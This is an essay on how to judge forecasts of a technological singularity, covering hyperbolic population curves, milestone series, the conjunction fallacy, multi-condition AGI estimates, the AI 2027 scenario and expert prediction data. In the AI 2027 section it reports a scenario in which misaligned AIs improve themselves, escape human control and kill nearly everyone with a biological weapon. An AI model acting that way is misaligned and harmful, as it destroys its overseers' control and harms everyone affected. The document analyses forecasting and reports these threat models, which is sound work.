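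The date is also less certain than the margin of 5.5 years suggests, because that margin assumes the growth law is correct and measures only the scatter of the estimates around it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests trying a doomsday near 2100 with k at 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. According to Yakovenko, an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He says even the two later dates allow decent fits to the data up to 2000.

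### When and why the population left the curve

Writers disagree about when the forecast failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News quotes second-hand, says the model matched reality only until the demographic picture changed, and dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says the population fell behind the curve from about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in the abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), says the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. Yakovenko says the data depart from the line after 2000.

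Most of this disagreement disappears when the growth rate and the total are considered separately. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate stopped rising in the early 1960s, so the growth law stopped holding then. But the total had started above the curve, and the curve took about three decades to catch up. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994 and 6.4 billion for 1998, when the real total was about 6 billion. The gap became obvious only after 2000, when the curve rose steeply.

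Anyone who watched only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well for thirty years after its growth law had failed. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner. *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography on the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website, includes a 1975 article in Science called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one of his own from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK, the formula's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many professional demographers.

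The assumption that a larger and more capable population would always grow faster proved wrong. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food production had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, not by raising birth rates. As mortality fell, families had fewer children, a change helped by contraception and the move to cities. The world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

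Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for almost exactly this. They calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as ways to do it.

The model's mathematics was sound. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who finds that the model agrees remarkably well with the data from 1600 to about 1950. In a recent Science article that the newspaper also quotes, the economist Javier Birchenall says the mistake was to turn a temporary demographic change into a timeless law.

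Yakovenko's replacement for the hyperbola still puts a turning point in the near future. In his curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well. But the world added about 80 million people a year between 2010 and 2023, and at that pace the population would pass his maximum in 2025. The latest United Nations projection, which Origo reports, has a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, so two curves can fit the same past data and still place the peak half a century apart.

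### A joke or a warning

The exact day was a joke, because the margin of error was five and a half years on either side. The fitted constant of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November 2026 was both a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. The paper also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been one, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago. It pointed out that no astronomer thought the universe was nearly that old.

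Time (1960) told its readers that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. In 1961 the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to Science that most of his colleagues took von Foerster's paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny (Sciencing, *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*).

The warning was serious, though. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would keep the population steady as a thermostat does a temperature. Its subtitle also makes the forecast conditional, saying that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two thousand years. Population growth did not continue that way, so the conditional sentence cannot be wrong. But the paper goes further when it states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that technology would feed a growing population for at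 least three more generations. A grader can fairly test the growth law behind those statements, and it did not hold.

### Milestones that seem to converge

Singularity forecasts often use a curve drawn through turning points in history, which can't be counted the way a population can. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a mid-2000s paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, begins with computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable machine from about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers from about one century after that, and the World Wide Web from 1990, another half century later. If the intervals go on halving, the next revolution comes 25 years after the Web, in 2015, and the series ends in 2040, because the remaining intervals (25 + 12.5 + 6.25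 and so on) add up to 50 years.

He then extends the pattern to all of human history, taking 2040 as the end and a lifetime as 80 years. He places the spread of modern humans out of Africa 512 lifetimes before the end, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128, writing 64, and Greek science and democracy 32. Printing in China comes at 16 lifetimes, the Renaissance and European printing at eight, the first steam engines at four, electricity and modern chemistry at two, and the first commercial computers at one. Personal computers and the Web come at half a lifetime, or about 2000. He allows an error of not much more than 10% on each date.

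The fit is looser than it sounds, because most entries bundle several developments, and at least one will usually fall near the required date. The entry at eight lifetimes before 2040, or 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance and the Reformation. The Reformation began in 1517, which is 523 years before 2040 rather than 640, an error of 18%. The series also gives dates but not events, so almost any notable invention around 2015 could count as a success.

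Schmidhuber doubts the pattern himself. He imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on European printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the series converges on 1540. He also says he may have picked out patterns that suit him, because he was born in 1963, would very much like to see the end of his own series, and should not expect to live long past 2040.

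### The same milestones with a ceiling

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that such a series need not converge. In 2002 he combined lists from thirteen sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil also charted these data in *The Singularity Is Near*.

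Modis assumes that all 28 milestones are about equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so his assumption makes the complexity each milestone adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He then fits two curves to these amounts, one exponential and one based on logistic growth, which rises to a peak and then falls.

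"Exponential" here means growth per milestone, not per year. When each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the last, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. In calendar time, this growth runs away just as hyperbolic growth does. The two curves fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the latest point, but they give very different dates for the next milestones.

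| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Continuing the exponential column would put every later milestone before about 2022. Modis saw no event since the Internet that belonged on the list, and concluded that the logistic curve was right and that the pace of change was at its peak.

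This is a fair test of the exponential curve, but Modis has a stake in the result and also decides what counts as a milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds AI to the list, with a date of 2023. By his own count, the logistic forecast put the next milestone ten years too late, an underprediction, while the exponential forecast put it fourteen years too early. The exponential forecast still does worse than the logistic one, because it also predicted four more milestones by 2021, and none of them has appeared on his list.

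The peak of his curve has moved too. In the earlier fit, complexity peaked at the milestone of the Internet and the genome. In the new fit, that milestone comes slightly before the peak, AI adds a little more, and the decline starts after AI. The next milestone is now due around 2050. Both peaks fell in the author's own time. That could be correct, but a logistic curve easily gives this result when the latest gaps between milestones have only just stopped shrinking quickly, because the data don't yet show how high the curve will go.

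### How forgetting can make history seem to speed up

Schmidhuber suggests that history may seem to accelerate even if it doesn't, because people and the history books they write may give the same amount of space to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, the last 40 years might get one chapter, the 40 before that another, the 80 before that a third, and the 160 before that a fourth. Every generation would then see important events crowding towards its own time. He thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who say the end is near.

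Modis made a similar point in 2012. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of important events because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. If events seem less important as time passes, few old ones will stand out, and the list will look exponential whatever the real pace of change.

Forgetting alone can make events seem to accelerate. Suppose one important event happens every ten years, forever, and all these events matter equally, so there is no acceleration. A historian has room for one event from 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40 years ago, one from 40 to 80 and so on, and always picks the oldest in each period. The surviving events are then 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years old.

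| Year of writing | Events on the list | Date on which the series converges |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 860, 1180, 1340, 1420, 1460, 1480 | 1500 |
| 2000 | 1360, 1680, 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980 | 2000 |

Each gap is half the one before, and the series always converges on the year of writing. Unlike the example, Schmidhuber's own series ends some decades after he wrote. But with a 10% error on each date, his seven oldest entries are each uncertain by at least 64 years, so we can hardly use them to distinguish an end in 2040 from an end in his own day. Only the entries from the last few centuries are precise enough for that, and he had the most events to choose from in those centuries.

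This explains how such lists could arise but does not prove that the acceleration is an illusion. Believers can reply that the pattern does not depend on one person's taste, since Kurzweil drew on lists by a range of historians and other writers. That answers the charge that he invented the milestones. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about forgetting because, as Schmidhuber observes, these historians are all contemporary and presumably share the bias. Lists written in 1600 or 1800 would be a better test.

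Modis, too, now doubts that forgetting explains everything. He argues that a handful of the greatest events should survive 700,000 years of history, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anything that important to have been forgotten. This is plausible for printing or the steam engine, but less convincing for the newest milestones, which later generations can still drop from the list.

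Some quantities do not depend on which events people remember. The number of components on a chip and the cost of a computation can be recorded directly. Historical population figures are rough, but demographers do not estimate them by asking which centuries seem eventful. The population did grow faster and faster for centuries, so acceleration can be real.

Even measured series support a date less strongly than milestone charts seem to. Moore's law describes exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose. Hyperbolic growth in measured series has not lasted. Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve, and similarly, estimates of world output show doubling times that shrank over most of history but stopped shrinking around 1960.

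### Checks to run on a converging curve

A test should begin with who chose the points and whether they knew what the curve was for. Von Foerster and colleagues do fairly well by this standard, since they took other people's population estimates and removed those that seemed to repeat one another. Modis's 2025 list is weaker. It combines three older lists, one of them partly his own, with 25 milestones that he obtained from ChatGPT and edited. Several eminent scientists added one or two suggestions each, but only after seeing his list. It would be better to have people who have not heard of the singularity debate choose the milestones, and to fix the rules for grouping events before anyone draws a curve.

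The next test is to move "today" back fifty years or more, delete everything that had not yet happened, and fit the curve again. Three of Modis's milestones are the Renaissance (which he dates to about 1461), the Industrial Revolution (1777) and the group of inventions around 1900 that includes the car and the aeroplane. The gaps are 316 and 123 years, so the second is about 0.39 times the first. Someone who projected this ratio forward in 1940 would have expected the next milestone in 1948 and the end of the series in about 1978. The first forecast would have been very accurate, because Modis dates nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA to about 1950, but nothing unusual happened in 1978. Three dates are very few, but this is the result we would expect if people forget older milestones, because the projected end would then stay a few decades ahead of whoever fits the curve.

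The doomsday equation did better on this test, at least by its authors' account. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's longer data set gives a less stable date. The curve he fits to the population before 1700 does not become infinite until 3130, and only the faster growth after 1700 brings the date forward to 2030. His early curve is not a pure hyperbola, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a date that moves by a thousand years when the fitted period changes is unreliable. A curve can also pass the test and still fail soon afterwards, as the population was about to depart from the doomsday curve when the equation was published.

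The last test is to ask what will stop the curve, because no real quantity becomes infinite. In 2020 the doomsday equation required the population to grow by about 14% a year, and eighteen months before the end it required a doubling in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Biology therefore guaranteed that the curve would fail before November 2026, but parents' decisions stopped it decades earlier. The limit that is easiest to prove is often not the one that acts first. For machines that improve machines, Thorstad has named one possible limit, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A forecaster who expects a runaway should say when this or some other limit will start to slow it, and how capable the machines will be by then.

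## How to weigh a detailed scenario or a long chain of conditions

A curve may give a date, but it doesn't explain how anything will happen, so forecasters who want an explanation break the future into parts. Some tell a story in which each event leads to the next, which tends to make the ending seem too likely. Others list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities, which can make almost anything look impossible if the list is long.

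The same rule of probability applies to stories and lists:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, because the probability of B given A is at most 1. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the story is probably wrong even though each step is likely.

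### Why detail makes a story more convincing

People often break this rule, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judged how well a description fits Linda instead of how many women it covers, and that adding "feminist" improved the fit.

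Students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of 75 students rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another 60 students chose which description to bet on, 56% made the same mistake. The share was 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Practising physicians also made the mistake in their own field, ranking a common symptom together with a rare one above the rare symptom alone in 91% of cases on average.

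The experiments closest to singularity forecasting asked people to estimate the probability of events in 1983. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, gave estimates. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Another 245 people, all students, answered similar questions. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

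| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

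Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of an invasion of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a cause that the others overlooked. If so, the mistake was the others' estimate of the plain outcome, which was too low. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for the oil question because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. A detailed scenario can therefore correct an estimate that was too low as well as inflate one that was reasonable.

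For the same reason, unpacking an event (naming the cases that make it up) tends to make people judge it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" were in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, which include all the "ing" words, and their median was only 4.7. Mentioning "ing" would presumably have raised their estimates. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later made unpacking part of a general theory of how people judge probabilities.

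A question about a singularity by 2050 will probably get a higher answer if it lists ways one could happen. A fair questioner would also list the ways progress might stall, though these are harder to tell as a story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome reached by one sequence of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. People can picture a plan succeeding more easily than all the ways it could fail.

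### How far the psychology applies to AI

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that superhuman machines could kill everyone, has used this research to criticise forecasts of the future. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he retells the experiment with the forecasters and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. His chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) covers many more biases. He ends it by warning that any true but unwelcome idea will seem to match some psychological error, so critics should find a factual mistake before they diagnose a psychological one. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, consider how such biases could distort public opinion and decisions about AI, and review possible remedies. These works apply general findings to AI but do not measure how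 strongly the biases affect people who forecast it.

Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times. In 2014, a project called Many Labs also reproduced anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, with thousands of people. But how many people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the researchers asked another group for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% made the error. The rate was 11% in a group that also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

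The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many biases disappear when people work with such frequencies. Collins, who reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his attempt to overturn the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman concede that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages can't show how often AI forecasters commit the fallacy. Forecasters can still use frequencies to guard against it. Someone asked about a scenario can imagine 100 futures, count those in which machines automate AI research, and then count how many of these also contain a war over the technology.

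### Ten conditions for 2043

A forecaster who takes the rule of probability seriously may have the opposite problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' probabilities for AGI arriving by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split AGI's arrival by then into ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

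| Condition to be met by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
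| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten conditions hold | 0.4% |

The low probability for the condition on running costs comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of no more than about 100 in fifteen years. It would still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so AGI would have to run on far less computation than a brain uses. They consider this possible but unlikely.

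The result is very sensitive to small changes that all go in the same direction. Ten factors of 0.6 give 0.6%, while ten of 0.8 give 11%, so two people who differ by 20 percentage points on each factor get answers almost eighteen times apart. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are twice as doubtful as they should be about every condition, halving each doubt turns 60% into 80% and 16% into 58%, and raises the final answer from 0.4% to 12%. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce low odds, and they discuss two ways in which their method could be unfair.

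One mistake is to use ordinary probabilities where conditional ones are needed. As an invented example, suppose AGI is equally likely to need a little computation or a lot. If it needs a little, there is a 30% chance that it will be cheap and an 80% chance that industry can build enough chips. If it needs a lot, the chances are 2% and 12%. The overall chances are then 16% for cheap AGI and 46% for enough chips, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 7%. But in nearly every future where AGI is cheap, it is cheap because it needs little computation, which also makes it easier to supply enough chips. The chance of enough chips given cheap AGI is therefore 76%, not 46%, and the true chance of both is 12%.

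Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their figures are already conditional. They assume, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also point out that conditioning can lower a probability, because governments are more likely to regulate machines that threaten people's jobs, and a country might go to war because a rival has invented AGI. This is a good answer in principle, but a reader still has to judge whether they have adjusted each figure enough, which is difficult because it's hard to imagine a world in which five unlikely things have already happened.

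The method could also be unfair if it leaves out alternative routes. If an outcome has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Someone who considers only one route will estimate 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their conditions are general enough to cover every route, because they don't assume any particular algorithm. Their one strong technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips made in expensive factories, and they defend it at length.

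That answer works better for the contest's definition of AGI than for a singularity. AGI would need robots to do nearly all valuable work at human cost, because much of that work is physical. But the machine that starts Good's intelligence explosion could do without a robot body at first, and its owner might pay far more than $25 an hour to run it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that superhuman but expensive AGI would not meet their definition, so their 0.4% is not an estimate of the probability of a singularity.

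They offer the list partly as a common framework for people who disagree, and invite readers to substitute their own figures. This is its greatest strength, because a believer and a doubter who both fill it in may find that they disagree mostly about the cost of computation. The list also draws attention to futures in which AI makes great progress but falls short of AGI. People can easily overlook these futures when they ask only whether AGI will arrive.

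But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got a much lower number than they had expected and concluded that their earlier intuition was wrong. The gap could equally mean that the list is flawed. One test would be to write a similar list for an invention that now exists, using only what people knew twenty years before it appeared. If careful lists regularly give such inventions a chance of less than 1%, the method is biased towards underprediction.

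### What the authors of AI 2027 meant by their scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *AI 2027* and wrote a story. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up its own research. By early 2027 they can do almost all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. The AIs then improve themselves, and by the end of the year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the companies keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a short slowdown gives researchers time to make the AIs safer.

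The authors wanted the scenario to be accurate and called it their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives the event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, then 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2027.

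Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as the date and the involvement of governments, and then filled in specifics that they knew were unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals that the AIs have in the story. By the conjunction rule, the whole story was at most about 20% likely even by his own estimate, before counting any other detail.

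Leaving out unlikely events can also distort a scenario, by making it too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have been too uneventful, although adding more strange events would have given critics more to attack.

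A reader can cross out every detail that the conclusion doesn't need. The theft by China makes the race in *AI 2027* closer, but machines could automate AI research without it. The reader can also cross out the biological weapon, since Lifland thinks that misaligned AIs in control of everything would have many ways to end human power. Most of the argument should then be about the remaining claims, which are that AI will automate research, that this will greatly speed up progress, and that people will fail to control the result.

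### How the authors graded the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, compared the scenario's first months with what happened. For each measured quantity, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. Its summary figure was about 65%, a pace at which real events take ten months to cover what the scenario covers in six and a half, so the scenario overpredicted progress in 2025. The organisation judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

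At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors first grouped related predictions and then averaged the groups, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown nearly as predicted. The authors preferred the lower figure because computing power is a weaker indicator of what AI can do. Their reasoning is sensible, but averaging the individual predictions is also reasonable and makes the scenario look much more accurate.

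In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. They had also dropped some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up with the story.

A pace figure can also mix up the speed of change with an error in the starting point. The authors had estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, and later decided that their estimate was too high. The real speedup was therefore below the scenario's from the start, and their measure counts that gap as slow progress. The pace figure for the length of coding task that AI could complete had a different problem. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025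 model but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, because the curve contained an error.

A pace figure leaves out predictions that have no number. For example, the story has China's leaders bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which AI Futures Project counted as a miss. AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, although it published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results. A good score for 2025 is weak evidence about 2027, because the early part of the story describes gradual improvement, which many people expected. The story's boldest claim, that machines will improve themselves to superintelligence within about a year, can't be graded until machines have automated coding.

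### The model behind the date

To forecast automated coding, Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to how much faster programmers work with AI. If programmers are u times as fast as they would be without it, the simplest version of the model assumes that u − 1 doubles every D months. The time until they are U times as fast is then:

months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current speed-up factor (u) at 2, its doubling time (D) at 5 months, and the factor needed for an "automated coder" (U) at 20. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The doubling applies to the amount by which the factor exceeds 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends on u and D, and nobody has measured either well. With D at 3.5 months, it would be November 2027.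 With u at 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound, and D still at 5 months, it would be spring 2030.

The authors also made forecasts from the length of tasks that AI can complete and from the revenue of AI companies. They were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. However, the three results are not independent, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they admitted they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. In 2025 Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, although the team's model pointed to December 2028, because he assumed the model had flaws the team had not found.

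The larger surprise came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

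If METR is right, the scenario was too fast on most of its measures for 2025 but too slow on the acceleration that matters most for an intelligence explosion. An average pace would hide this difference. But METR said it would not be surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7, and the five-month lead could disappear.

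In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the whole approach rests on the wrong evidence, because forecasters rely on tests with clear right answers and real work is messier. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or projections of METR's chart implied. Naam and METR are measuring different things, so both could be right. AI might speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks long before it can take on a long project alone.

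The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. The scenario has AI improving itself by then, so the two forecasts disagree about something people will soon be able to observe. The comparison would be a better test if both sides agreed beforehand how large a speed-up counts as meaningful.

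## How to read the dates that experts give

Readers who can't judge a curve or a scenario themselves usually ask what the experts think. AI researchers know much more about AI than most people, but building a system is a different skill from predicting when someone will build a far better one. The experts whose dates reach the public may also expect faster progress than equally well-informed people who stay silent.

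### Why expertise helps less than usual

Armstrong and Sotala listed the conditions under which experts tend to perform well, drawing on work by psychologists such as James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Forecasts of human-level AI meet few of these conditions.

| Experts tend to do well when | For someone dating human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | Most never learn |
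| The task repeats | The event would happen once |
| Other experts see the problem the same way | Dates fifty years apart are common |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Nobody has seen the machine |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They can, but many don't |
| People expect some errors | People do |

Feedback matters most. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but a researcher who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 has learned nothing about the quality of that guess in thirty-six years. Forecasters can do better by dividing the problem into parts, making short-range predictions that test the same reasoning, or turning their criteria into a simple formula, which often predicts better than the experts who supplied them. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many forecasters did none of this and relied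 on intuition.

Disagreement among experts is also a reason to doubt their dates. If people with the same training give dates fifty years apart, their training can't be what determines the date. The average of many guesses could still be good if their errors were independent, but the errors won't be independent if most of the experts share a habit of thought, or if the same kind of person tends to become an expert.

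### What 95 predictions have in common

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The predictions went back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental ability.

In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a slightly subhuman or a superhuman machine, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it. One of the 95 predictions was his own 2007 guess of 2207, which he no longer believed.

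This procedure can distort what people meant. Armstrong's rule can date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts made this point in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It edited the data to remove duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 predictions. It then recorded the first year in which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

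Armstrong and Sotala used their version to test the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions by "experts", 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had clustered around similar time spans.

Forecasts that cluster at twenty years could be right, but they become suspicious when forecasters keep giving the same answer as the years pass. If one person says "twenty years" in 1975 and another says it in 2005, at least one of them is badly wrong. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar when measured in years remaining. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the data contain little information about longer periods.

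### Do forecasters predict AI just before they die?

Forecasters may also give near dates because they hope AI will save them from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers and live forever. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the year each forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every forecaster.

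Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, collected predictions of the singularity for his essay *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He proposed a "Maes–Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most hopeful predictions about technology fall just within the forecaster's remaining lifetime. In half of his cases, the forecaster would live to see the predicted date, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. That assumption makes the result unimpressive, because a forecaster aged 45 would have 55 years left, and any date in that period would count in favour of the law.

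Armstrong and Sotala tried a stricter test on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. If people predict AI for the end of their own lives, the predicted date should be close to the forecaster's expected date of death. Only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of it. AI Impacts compared the forecasters' ages with the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone named the year of their own death, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty, so the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

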